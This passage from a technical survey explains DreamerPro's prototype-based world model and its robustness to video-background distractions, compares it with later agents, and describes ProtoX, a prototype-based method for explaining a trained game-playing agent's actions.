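$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Dreamer}} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) + \log p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when a decoder network reconstructs the image from the latent state and the result matches the original. The second term is high when the model predicts the reward well. The last is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's estimate of $s_t$ changes once the image is included. Keeping the divergence small makes latent states predictable from the past.

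The imaginary sequences contain latent states and rewards but no images, so the policy never needs the decoder. Dreamer includes a decoder only because rewards alone carry too little information to train an image encoder well.

The reconstruction term weights every pixel equally, which is a problem when distractions fill most of the image. Suppose a robot covers 400 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, moving traffic fills the other 3,696, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over all pixels. If the model ignores the robot's pose, its squared error might average 0.10 on the robot's pixels, for a loss of 20. If it ignores the traffic and draws an average street, the squared error might average only 0.04 on the traffic's pixels, but the loss is 74. Learning the traffic would therefore reduce the loss almost four times as much as learning the pose. An error of 0.1 in the predicted reward adds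 only 0.005 to the loss.

A still background does little harm, because the decoder can store it in its weights and add it to every image it reconstructs. But the latent state has to encode a moving background, such as traffic, because it changes from frame to frame. The world model must then predict the traffic as well as the robot, and the policy has to find the robot's pose in a latent state that also describes passing cars.

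In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem, a conflict between the reconstruction and KL terms. The reconstruction term pushes information about the current image into the latent state, while the KL term pushes out whatever the model couldn't have predicted. With a plain background, most of what changes in the image follows from the agent's action, so the two terms seldom conflict. Traffic in a background video moves independently of the agent's actions, so they conflict more often. On a walking task with video backgrounds, the gradients that the two terms sent to the encoder pointed in opposing directions more than half the time, both in Dreamer and in three related agents that reconstruct images.

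### Contrastive learning and TPC

A model can also check whether a latent state fits its image without drawing anything. In contrastive learning, it has to pick out the matching image from a set that contains other images as well. A common loss for this is InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{f(o_t, s_t)}{\sum_{j} f(o_j, s_t)}$$

The function $f$ scores how well an image fits a latent state, and the sum runs over the true image and all the others. If 100 images fit equally well, the loss is $\ln 100$, about 4.6. It approaches 0 as the true image's score approaches the whole sum.

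Nguyen, Shu and colleagues applied a loss of this kind across time in *Temporal Predictive Coding for Model-Based Planning in Latent Space* (2021). Their method, TPC, trains a model to predict the next embedding from what came before and match the prediction to the right image. Unpredictable content doesn't help with this, so the latent state can leave it out. TPC consistently beat Dreamer when the background was noisy.

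On plain backgrounds, however, TPC sometimes did far worse than Dreamer. In the tests of Deng and colleagues, described below, it scored 222 on a running task where Dreamer scored 737. Contrastive learning also treats every other image in the batch as a wrong answer, even if it shows the same situation. Sun and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah stuck in one posture early in training. Consecutive images show the same thing, but the loss still pushes them apart. Contrastive methods also usually need large batches to provide enough wrong answers to learn from.

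SwAV had compared each image with a set of prototypes instead of comparing pairs of images. Deng and colleagues expected this to make a world model robust to distractions without losing performance on plain backgrounds.

### How DreamerPro trains its world model

DreamerPro keeps Dreamer's memory, reward prediction and policy training, and replaces only the reconstruction term. Training takes a batch of recorded sequences, 2,500 images in total, and makes two views of each sequence by shifting its images slightly at random. Within a view, every image in the sequence gets the same shift, which avoids adding false motion.

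Both views pass through the encoder. A further layer reduces each embedding to 32 numbers and scales it to length 1. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 over the embedding's dot products with 2,500 prototypes gives a soft assignment $v_t$, which depends only on the current image. The world model also processes both views and computes a latent state for each image. The same steps turn the latent state into a second soft assignment, $u_t$, which can also depend on earlier images and actions.

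As in Proto-RL, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's weights move 5% of the way towards the encoder's current weights. Three rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp balancing turn the copy's dot products into target assignments $w_t$, separately for each view.

There are two losses, here written as quantities to maximise. The index $i$ stands for one of the two views (1 or 2), so that $3-i$ is the other view, and $k$ runs over the prototypes:

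$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SwAV}}^t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{k} w_{t,k}^{(i)} \log v_{t,k}^{(3-i)}$$

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Temp}}^t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{k} w_{t,k}^{(i)} \log u_{t,k}^{(i)}$$

The first loss is SwAV's, in which one view predicts the target of the other. It treats each image separately and ignores time. The second, the temporal loss, makes the latent state predict the target of its own view. This trains the world model to keep track of whatever determines how images are assigned to prototypes. It also moves the prototypes towards vectors that the world model can produce from its memory.

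The complete objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{DreamerPro}} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathcal{J}_{\text{Temp}}^t + \mathcal{J}_{\text{SwAV}}^t + \mathcal{J}_{\text{R}}^t - \mathcal{J}_{\text{KL}}^t\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{R}}^t$ and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{KL}}^t$ are Dreamer's reward and KL terms, averaged over the two views. The two prototype losses together take the place of $\log p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)$. Deng and colleagues describe the temporal loss as reconstructing an image's cluster assignment instead of the image. That is a much smaller job. Naming one of 2,500 prototypes takes about 11 bits of information, whereas a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers.

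Two adjustments made training more stable. The prototypes stay fixed for the first 10,000 updates, and with video backgrounds an extra loss keeps the projected vectors close to length 1 before they are scaled. After training, the agent no longer uses the prototypes, since its policy takes the latent state directly as input.

### Results with plain backgrounds and driving videos

Deng and colleagues compared Dreamer, TPC and DreamerPro on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They tested the agents with the usual plain backgrounds and with backgrounds replaced by clips of people driving cars, taken from a large collection of online videos. The test clips were different from the training clips, so an agent could not succeed by memorising them. Each agent trained three times on each task, with different random seeds, for a million simulation steps each time. The highest possible score is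 1,000.

| Task | Plain: Dreamer | Plain: TPC | Plain: DreamerPro | Videos: Dreamer | Videos: TPC | Videos: DreamerPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup* | 820 | 770 | 813 | 126 | 521 | 671 |
| Cheetah Run | 840 | 782 | 897 | 30 | 444 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 967 | 948 | 961 | 88 | 477 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 559 | 524 | 811 | 10 | 655 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 721 | 503 | 873 | 82 | 462 | 641 |
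| Walker Run | 737 | 222 | 784 | 35 | 161 | 394 |

*On plain backgrounds, this task used a harder version with sparse rewards.

Dreamer failed on all six tasks with driving videos, and DreamerPro had the highest score on five of them. TPC scored higher on the sixth, Cheetah Run, with 444 to DreamerPro's 349. On average, DreamerPro scored 3.6% below the best agent for each task, compared with 22.2% for TPC and 89.0% for Dreamer.

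With three seeds, some of these differences mean little. On Cup Catch, DreamerPro led TPC by 16 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 109 and 175. Its leads on Finger Spin and Reacher Easy were only slightly larger than the standard deviations. Its clearest lead was on Walker Run, where it scored 394 ± 33 and TPC scored 161 ± 6.

DreamerPro was much less sensitive to the traffic videos than Dreamer, but they still affected it. Its score fell by half on Walker Run and by 61% on Cheetah Run, though it didn't fall on Finger Spin.

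On plain backgrounds, DreamerPro matched or beat Dreamer on four of six tasks and fell short by 6 and 7 points on the other two. The largest gain, on Finger Spin, depended on the seed. Two runs scored above 950, close to the best possible behaviour, and the third settled at about 500. In the 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues claimed large gains both with and without distractions. In the 2022 conference version, they claimed better overall performance than contrastive agents when distractions were present, but only "similar performance as Dreamer" without them. The later claim fits the scores better. In the slides for their conference talk, they likewise present DreamerPro as gaining robustness without sacrificing performance on plain backgrounds.

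Removing either prototype loss made the agent perform worse. Without the temporal loss, the method amounts to adding SwAV to Dreamer, and the world model gets no training signal from the prototypes. With only the temporal loss, the encoder learns too little from the images to produce useful targets. The design therefore needs both losses, but this experiment doesn't show which of them keeps the background out.

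### What keeps the background out

Neither prototype loss uses information about the task. A random shift moves the robot and the traffic together and leaves both recognisable, so the model could use either to match the two views. The temporal loss doesn't favour the robot over the traffic either, because the latent state includes information from the current image. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) object that the features learned by both contrastive and prototype methods may be unrelated to the task.

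The number of prototypes makes the objection more serious. As in Proto-RL, there are as many prototypes as images in a batch, here 2,500, so each prototype gets a total weight of one image. The targets are also very sharp, because DreamerPro sets the balancing's smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ to 0.0125, a quarter of SwAV's value. If an image's dot product with one prototype is 0.1 higher than with another, its weight before balancing is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as large. With SwAV's setting it would be 7.4 times as large. Within a batch, each prototype's weight therefore tends to come almost entirely from one image.

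Deng and colleagues deliberately used 2,500 prototypes, about one for each image in the batch, to push the embeddings of different images apart. This makes DreamerPro closer to contrastive learning than its use of clusters suggests. It also computes about as many dot products per view (2,500 × 2,500) as a method that compares every image with every other. Because the batch consists of sequences, balancing the images across prototypes also spreads out consecutive frames that look nearly the same.

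A prototype can still represent a group of images over the whole training run. By the end, the agent has recorded about 500,000 images, or 200 per prototype. But those 200 images could share a pose or a type of street scene. The losses alone might well lead to grouping by street scene, because the targets require the encoder to tell images apart and a video background is an easy way to do so.

Three other parts of the design counteract this. The assignment carries few bits, so the latent state doesn't need to store fine detail. The KL term discourages content that the world model can't predict, although a driving video is fairly predictable from one frame to the next. Of the three, only the reward term favours content for its relevance to the task.

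With video backgrounds, Deng and colleagues multiplied the reward term by 1,000. If the reward loss is half the squared error, an error of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the total loss at the normal weight and 5 at the raised weight. By comparison, each prototype loss is at most $\ln 2500$, or about 7.8, when the predicted assignment is spread evenly over all 2,500 prototypes. The raised weight therefore makes the reward one of the main influences on the encoder, when it would otherwise be negligible.

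The raised reward weight can't explain why DreamerPro beat the other two agents, because the instructions in *dreamer pro*, the code that Deng, Jang and Ahn released, apply it to all three agents with video backgrounds and to none with plain ones. Dreamer failed even with the raised weight. However, Deng and colleagues reported no video results for DreamerPro at the normal weight, so it is unclear how much the prototypes can filter out alone. They also didn't test an agent with the raised weight and no image loss at all. They considered this unnecessary because Dreamer had already failed without an image loss, but that earlier test didn't use the raised weight on driving videos.

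Later results suggest that such an agent might have done quite well. RePo, a world-model agent from 2023, has no image loss. It limits how much information the latent state takes from each image and trains that state to predict rewards. In tests by Sun and colleagues, RePo scored 470 on Walker Run with video backgrounds, against 171 for Dreamer, and it improved further when they added an image loss. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing the decoder and relying on the reward, with a further gain from the image loss.

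Results on tasks with sparse rewards suggest the same thing. DreamerPro scored 813 on the sparse version of Cartpole Swingup with a plain background, but in preliminary runs with driving videos, it and the other agents scored close to zero, so Deng and colleagues switched to the ordinary version. Kim and colleagues later ran the sparse version with videos, and again neither DreamerPro nor the other earlier methods they tested could solve it. If the prototypes separated the pole from the traffic without help from the reward, DreamerPro's score should have dropped less. Another possible explanation is that distractions make the reward harder to find.

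Neither the 2021 paper nor the talk shows which images lie closest to a given prototype, as Yarats and colleagues had done for Proto-RL, so it is unclear what the prototypes encode. The slides include a visualization of the latent states of all three agents, for Cup Catch after 100,000 steps and Walker Run after a million. This gives some evidence of what the world model keeps, but not of what any one of the 2,500 prototypes stands for. A simple check would be to look at the images nearest each prototype. If they showed the same pose in front of different videos, that would support the claim that prototypes filter out distractions, while different poses in front of the same video would count against it.

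### Grouping images by behaviour

One response is to build the task into the measure of similarity. A bisimulation metric compares two situations by the rewards they lead to, and ignores how they look. In its usual form, the distance between situations $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x, y) = |r_x - r_y| + \gamma\, W(P_x, P_y)$$

Here $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the immediate rewards, and $W$ is the distance between the distributions over next states, $P_x$ and $P_y$, measured using $d$ itself. Two images of a walker in the same pose have a distance of 0 even if the background is a motorway in one and a car park in the other.

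Liu, Zhou and colleagues combined this metric with prototypes in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning with Distractions* (AAAI 2023). Their method alternates between assigning images to prototypes by bisimulation distance and updating the prototypes to fit the new assignments. Each group should then contain situations that call for similar behaviour, which is closer to what a person would expect a prototype to mean.

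The metric needs rewards to compare. If the agent has never earned a reward, all the rewards in the formula are 0, so a distance of 0 between every pair of situations satisfies the formula. The metric therefore offers little help with the sparse-reward tasks on which DreamerPro failed. The agent also has to learn the metric from images, which can go wrong. Deng and colleagues note that DBC, an earlier agent that used bisimulation without prototypes, did not generalise to backgrounds it had not seen in training.

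### Distraction-robust world models from 2024 to 2026

More recent agents have mostly dealt with distractions in other ways. Kim and colleagues' Segmentation Dreamer keeps the decoder but trains it to reconstruct only the relevant parts of the image. Masks marking these parts come from the simulator or from a segmentation model, which outlines objects and is adapted using one to ten labelled examples. The masks are needed only in training. Because segmentation models sometimes miss part of the robot, a second decoder predicts the mask from the latent state, and the loss skips pixels that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model does not.

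In the Segmentation Dreamer experiments, another group tested DreamerPro on six control tasks with driving videos, using four seeds. DreamerPro was the most competitive of the four earlier methods, ahead of RePo and two others, though it needed more experience than Segmentation Dreamer and usually ended with lower scores. This is good evidence that the original results, which used three seeds, were not due to chance. DreamerPro and RePo came from two lines of work that used slightly different set-ups, and these experiments were the first to compare them.

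Those set-ups matter when one reads scores from different papers. MInCo's are much higher than DreamerPro's, but Sun and colleagues did not run DreamerPro.

| Test with video backgrounds | Agent | Walker Run | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Dreamer | 35 | 30 |
| | DreamerPro | 394 | 349 |
| Sun and colleagues | Dreamer | 171 | 100 |
| | RePo | 470 | 587 |
| | MInCo | 601 | 736 |
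| Kim and colleagues | Segmentation Dreamer, one labelled example | 730 | 619 |

Dreamer scored almost five times as much on Walker Run in the second video test as in the first, even though its score with plain backgrounds was lower in the second (541 against 737). The second video test was therefore probably easier. Video tests also differ in how they treat the ground. Kim and colleagues left it visible in front of the videos, whereas Deng and colleagues considered a test with visible ground less challenging. The ground can affect the result, since Segmentation Dreamer learned Cheetah Run faster when its masks included the ground as well as the cheetah.

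MInCo nevertheless looks strong by its own standard, since it kept 94% of its plain-background score on Walker Run and 89% on Cheetah Run. It resembles DreamerPro without the prototypes. It also makes two randomly shifted views, but trains the encoder directly to give them similar embeddings, using SimSiam, which needs no wrong answers for comparison. Like RECODE's encoder, MInCo's learns to identify the action taken between two images. The weight of the KL term starts between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and rises during training, so that the encoder can settle before the world model has to make good predictions. The agent performed much worse when this weight was kept constant.

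Sun and colleagues also examined what the latent state contains. They trained a decoder on the finished latent states without letting it influence them. The decoder's images reproduced the robot's movements but not the videos. The same test would work for DreamerPro.

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DreamerPro on DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, which improved its performance. When they removed the random shifts, DreamerPro's average over 20 tasks dropped almost to the level of a Dreamer with no image loss. Balancing alone therefore doesn't make the prototypes useful. Without the shifts, the encoder can probably meet the targets using any accidental detail that distinguishes the images.

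One drawback of the shifts is that they can blur or remove small objects. Morihira and colleagues made five control tasks harder by shrinking the important objects, in one case to a third of their size. Their agent, R2-Dreamer, uses no shifts and did far better on these tasks than the other agents. Adding shifts made it perform much worse on them, although it had helped slightly on the ordinary tasks.

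R2-Dreamer has neither a decoder nor prototypes. It compares the features of the image embedding with those that a simple layer computes from the latent state, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across the batch, between feature $i$ of one and feature $j$ of the other. The first sum makes each feature of the latent state follow the matching feature of the image. The second prevents different features from repeating the same information, and so guards against collapse, as balancing does in DreamerPro. A million steps on a walking task took 4.4 hours with R2-Dreamer, 7.0 with a comparable Dreamer and 10.4 with DreamerPro, which has to process two views. Deng and colleagues had hoped that dropping the decoder would save computation, but in this version of DreamerPro it did not.

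Morihira and colleagues left moving backgrounds for future work. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested R2-Dreamer, but not DreamerPro, with such backgrounds. They used videos played normally and frames shown in random order. R2-Dreamer performed best on most of the six tasks with normal playback. With random frames, their own agent, StarWM, performed best on five of the six.

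StarWM learns an attention map that selects parts of the image, and its world model has to reconstruct only those parts. A separate network handles the rest of the image, and the agent discards that network's output when it imagines future steps. Two losses train the attention map, and the reconstruction loss can't alter it. One is for predicting the agent's action from consecutive images, and the other is a contrastive loss that favours content that stays consistent over time.

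This design shows when a filter that doesn't use rewards fails. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target that stays still, so predicting the arm's action doesn't help the agent detect the target. StarWM scored 690 with random frames, where the target was the only consistent thing besides the arm. It scored 391 with normal videos, which are also consistent over time and drew attention away from the target. After Zhang and colleagues let reward prediction influence the attention map, the score with normal videos rose to 789. They conclude that a model can't determine from images alone whether something predictable but outside the agent's control matters to the task. The same limit applies to DreamerPro's prototype losses, so the raised reward weight seems important to that method.

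Driving videos are also a fairly mild distraction, because no task in these tests depends on a car. *World Models with Configurable Perception*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses moving copies of the objects that matter as distractions. In one environment, an agent must push a T-shaped block into position while up to eight similar blocks in other colours move around it. A block irrelevant to one instruction may be the target of the next, so no fixed filter can be right for both.

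The ConfigWM agent receives a description of the task in words, which its encoder uses to select what to keep. The encoder learns to do this from pairs of images that are identical except for the added objects. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept on average 83.8% of the success rate it had without them, while the other world models kept 42.0%. Training the other models on images with distractors did not reliably solve the problem. DreamerPro was not one of those models, but its encoder receives no task description, so it would have to give an image the same embedding whichever block the agent was supposed to push.

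## ProtoX: explaining a trained agent by similar scenarios, 2022

Ragodos and colleagues presented ProtoX at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. It uses example prototypes to explain an agent's actions, which the cluster prototypes in Proto-RL and DreamerPro can't do. ProtoX learns to imitate a trained agent and explains each action by comparing the current state with a small set of recorded states. If the agent makes Mario jump in front of a pipe in Super Mario Bros., ProtoX might show earlier jumps over a pipe and over a hole in the ground.

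ProtoX learns to imitate a trained agent by behavioural cloning. The black-box agent plays the game while a program records each state and the action the agent took there. A second network then learns to predict the action from the state. Ragodos and colleagues trained it on 30,000 of these state-action pairs, and didn't need the agent's weights or the game once the pairs were recorded.

### Visual similarity and scenario similarity

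ProtoPNet compares birds with other birds, and birds that look alike usually belong to the same species. In a game, visual similarity is a less reliable guide to what the agent will do. Mario runs towards a pipe at one moment and jumps at the next, although the two screens are almost identical. He also has to jump over both holes in the ground and green pipes, which look nothing alike.

Ragodos and colleagues therefore distinguish visual similarity, or how alike two screens look, from scenario similarity. A scenario is a set of states in which the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. They wanted ProtoX to account for both kinds of similarity. People may distrust an explanation that pairs two completely different pictures for no visible reason, but an explainer that only matched pictures would miss what the hole and the pipe have in common. ProtoX first learns visual similarity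 in its encoder, then adjusts the distances to fit the agent's actions.

### Training the encoder

Nobody has labelled which game states look alike, so the encoder learns from the order of the recording. States a moment apart usually look similar, while states far apart in time usually don't. For each state $s_t$, called the anchor, the algorithm picks three others:

- a positive $s_t^+$, from a short time window around the anchor, in which the agent took the same action
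- a near negative $s_t^-$, from the same window, in which the agent took a different action
- a far negative $s_t^{--}$, from outside the window

With $f$ as the encoder, the quadruplet loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \max\big(\lVert f(s_t) - f(s_t^+)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(s_t) - f(s_t^-)\rVert^2 + m_1,\ 0\big) \\ & + \max\big(\lVert f(s_t) - f(s_t^+)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(s_t^-) - f(s_t^{--})\rVert^2 + m_2,\ 0\big)\end{aligned}$$

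The top line pushes the anchor closer to the positive than to the near negative, by a margin of at least $m_1$. If the squared distance from the anchor is 1.0 to the positive and 1.5 to the near negative, and $m_1$ is 1, the top line adds 0.5 to the loss. It adds nothing once the squared distance to the near negative reaches 2.0. The bottom line does the same for the distance between the two negatives, which come from different parts of the game.

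The near negative trains the encoder to separate screens that look almost the same but led to different actions, so the encoder's distances depend on the agent's behaviour as well as on appearance. The far negative relies on the assumption that moments far apart in time look different. That assumption fits Super Mario, where the screen scrolls to the right, better than Pong, where the ball and paddles keep returning to similar positions.

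The encoder is also part of a variational auto-encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Pre-training adds the usual reconstruction loss to the quadruplet loss. Ragodos and colleagues froze the encoder after pre-training. To check it, they took a state in which Mario was jumping over a hole and overlaid the 30 states with the closest embeddings. These also showed Mario in mid-jump over a hole.

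### The near-isometry layer

Nothing in this pre-training places a pipe near a hole. ProtoX therefore multiplies each embedding by a matrix $A$, which it learns while learning to predict the agent's actions. An unrestricted matrix could undo what the encoder had learned, so the training loss includes a penalty:

$$\text{Iso} = \lVert A^\top A - I \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. If $A^\top A$ equals $I$, the layer is an isometry: it only rotates or reflects the latent space, and every distance stays the same. If the norm of $A^\top A - I$ is at most 0.1, no squared distance can grow or shrink by more than 10%.

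A change of 10% would hardly bring the embeddings of a hole and a pipe together. But the penalty is only one part of the loss, so training can produce a larger distortion if it improves the predictions. Suppose the two embeddings have a squared distance of 100, of which 90 lies along one direction in latent space. Flattening that direction would reduce the squared distance to 10 and add only 1 to the penalty. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the weight of the penalty, which the researchers choose, so they have some control over the balance between visual and scenario similarity.

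After this layer, the 30 states closest to the jump over the hole included jumps over a green pipe, as Ragodos and colleagues wanted. However, the recording doesn't include the reasons for the agent's actions, so ProtoX can learn that the agent jumps in both situations but has no direct evidence that it does so for the same reason.

### How ProtoX chooses an action

Training begins with $K$ prototypes for each action. Each prototype represents a whole state, rather than one patch of a photograph as in ProtoPNet, so a close match doesn't show which part of the screen was responsible.

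If $x$ is the current state and $p_k^{a'}$ is prototype $k$ of action $a'$, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(x, p_k^{a'}) = \exp\big(-\beta \lVert A f(x) - p_k^{a'} \rVert\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.05$. The similarity is 1 when the two coincide and halves with every 13.9 units of distance. ProtoX then computes an evidence score for each action $a$:

$$e^a(x) = \sum_{a'} \sum_k w_{a',k}^{a}\, \text{sim}(x, p_k^{a'})$$

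The weight $w_{a',k}^{a}$ measures how strongly that prototype counts for or against action $a$. ProtoX picks the action with the most evidence.

The following table is a worked example of one decision, in which Mario is standing in front of a pipe and can either run right or jump right. The example uses four prototypes, and all the distances and weights are invented.

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for running | Weight for jumping | Evidence for running | Evidence for jumping |
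|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump over a pipe | 4 | 0.82 | −5 | 12 | −4.1 | 9.8 |
| Jump over a hole | 12 | 0.55 | −4 | 10 | −2.2 | 5.5 |
| Jump to hit a brick | 30 | 0.22 | −3 | 8 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| Run over open ground | 20 | 0.37 | 14 | −6 | 5.2 | −2.2 |
| Total | | | | | −1.8 | 14.9 |

Jumping wins by 14.9 to −1.8. The hole prototype contributes 5.5 to the result even though there is no hole on the screen. It would have contributed only 1.4 if the near-isometry layer had left it at a distance of 40. In a real example from Ragodos and colleagues, Mario also stood before a pipe, and jumping right won with an evidence score of 27.8. The supporting prototypes showed a pipe, a hole and a brick with a question mark.

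### Learning the prototypes and removing duplicates

With the encoder frozen, training adjusts the matrix $A$, the prototypes and the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ProtoX}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\,\text{Sep} + \lambda_2\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_3\,\text{Rep} + \lambda_4\,\text{Iso}$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ penalises wrong predictions of the agent's action, and the $\lambda$ values set the importance of the other terms. The clustering and separation terms come from ProtoPNet. If the agent took action $y_i$ in recorded state $x_i$, and there are $n$ recorded states, they are

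$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_k \lVert A f(x_i) - p_k^{y_i} \rVert, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{k,\,a \neq y_i} \lVert A f(x_i) - p_k^{a} \rVert$$

They now act on states and actions instead of patches and species.

A prototype could satisfy both terms while lying in an empty part of the latent space, provided that other prototypes covered the states. The representability term prevents this by pulling every prototype towards some recorded state:

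$$\text{Rep} = \sum_{a}\sum_k \min_i \lVert A f(x_i) - p_k^a \rVert^2$$

Every 25 passes through the data, projection replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded state's embedding, as in ProtoPNet. The representability term keeps this change small. ProtoPNet searches only photographs of the prototype's own species, but the formula for ProtoX includes all recorded states. A prototype learned for jumping could therefore be replaced with the embedding of a state in which the agent was running, although the separation term makes this unlikely.

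Many prototypes end up at the same recorded state. ProtoX merges these duplicates and combines their weights, which doesn't change the scores because evidence is a weighted sum. Ragodos and colleagues started with far more prototypes than they expected to need. On level 1-1 of Super Mario, the number fell from 350 to 17. The final numbers were 12 for level 8-3, 33 for Pong and 42 for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers.

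This lets a person look through all the prototypes for a game, which would be tedious with 350. A full explanation of one action still adds up contributions from every prototype, so showing only the three or four closest leaves out part of the calculation.

### How often ProtoX agrees with the agent

Ragodos and colleagues trained agents for Pong and Seaquest with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used existing PPO agents for the two Mario levels. For each game they collected 10,000 test states and measured fidelity, the share of states in which the explainer's action matched the agent's.

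The ProtoX paper also measured agreement on 10,000 flip points, states in which the agent's action differs from its previous one. Consecutive screens usually look much the same, so a person is most likely to want an explanation when the action changes.

ProtoX was compared with three other methods. VIPER, described earlier, built decision trees from hand-extracted features in Pong and Seaquest, but Super Mario was too complex for this. GAIfO (generative adversarial imitation from observation) is a black-box imitator that trains by playing the game. A ResNet, an ordinary image network, learned from the same recordings as ProtoX but had no prototypes.

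| Game and test states | ProtoX | ResNet | VIPER | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all | 95% | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Pong, flip points | 84% | 80% | 44% | 22% |
| Seaquest, all | 96% | 98% | 31% | 11% |
| Seaquest, flip points | 87% | 99% | 24% | 6% |
| Mario 1-1, all | 93% | 99% | – | 33% |
| Mario 1-1, flip points | 94% | 97% | – | 18% |
| Mario 8-3, all | 95% | 99% | – | 25% |
| Mario 8-3, flip points | 89% | 99% | – | 16% |

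The ResNet is the most useful comparison because it shows how much fidelity ProtoX loses by using prototypes. The average loss was 3 percentage points over all states, ranging from none in Pong to 6 points on Mario 1-1. This is a small loss in exchange for an explanation, but Ragodos and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

GAIfO is a weak competitor here. Its 19% in Pong is close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six actions, and Ragodos and colleagues note that methods of its kind usually do badly on Atari games. VIPER's low score is more surprising, since the original VIPER tree for Pong won every point. But a tree can play well and still have low fidelity, because any action that differs from the agent's counts as an error, even though a different movement may not affect the game when the ball is moving away. The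 trees were already large, with up to 10 levels and thousands of nodes, and making them deeper raised fidelity by less than 3 percentage points.

At flip points, ProtoX's error rate roughly tripled in Pong, from 5% to 16%, and in Seaquest, from 4% to 13%. It more than doubled in Mario 8-3 and hardly changed in Mario 1-1. The ResNet was 10 to 12 percentage points better than ProtoX at flip points in Seaquest and Mario 8-3, so the prototypes reduce fidelity more there than the average suggests.

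### Imitators that repeat the previous action

The results at flip points are still encouraging, because they rule out a common way of getting high fidelity, which is to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. An imitator that repeats the driver's previous action would be right at every step except the one at which the light changes, but on the road it would never set off. Even an imitator that doesn't receive the previous action as an input can often infer it from two consecutive frames, and ProtoX also receives several frames at once.

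If an agent changes its action at 2 steps in 100, a copycat that always repeats the agent's previous action will agree with it 98% of the time, which is more than ProtoX achieved in any of the four games. But the copycat will score 0% at flip points, the steps where the agent changes its action. ProtoX scored between 84% and 94% at those steps, so it must have learned something about when the changes happen.

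In the invented Mario decision, suppose that one step earlier the state was 24 units from the pipe prototype, 26 from the hole, 36 from the brick and 5 from open ground. With the same weights, ProtoX would have chosen running, by 7.8 to 3.0. For ProtoX to switch to jumping at the right moment, the distance to the pipe prototype has to fall from 24 to 4 in a single step, although the screen barely changes. The near negatives in the quadruplet loss train the encoder to produce such large changes in distance.

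Giving some states more weight at this stage of training might raise ProtoX's agreement at flip points without adding any prototypes. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) chose such states by first training a small network to predict the expert's action from its earlier actions alone. They then gave more weight to the states where this network failed when they trained the imitator itself, which improved performance in a driving simulator and on simulated robots.

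### An explanation of the imitator

ProtoX's evidence scores show exactly how ProtoX chose its action, but the agent chose its own action using a different network, which contains no prototypes. The explanation applies to the agent only if both networks respond to the same things on the screen, and high fidelity on recorded games does not establish that they do.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of pedestrians, and the light is an effect of braking, but the network can predict braking very well from the light, even on recordings it has never seen. If ProtoX had learned from these recordings, its prototypes for braking might match the current image because of the light, while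 a person looking at them would see pedestrians in the road.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Pong by printing the expert's previous action as a small number in a corner of the screen. The imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but played worse. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also describes confused imitators as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly once they act. Ragodos and colleagues measured the explainer's agreement with the agent on states the agent had reached, and state that an explainer need not play well.

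Ordinary Pong has this ambiguity even without an added number. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can choose its move by watching either. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They noticed the problem in an agent whose decision tree they could read, because the tree relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, black-box agents trained with PPO fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of these agents had looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

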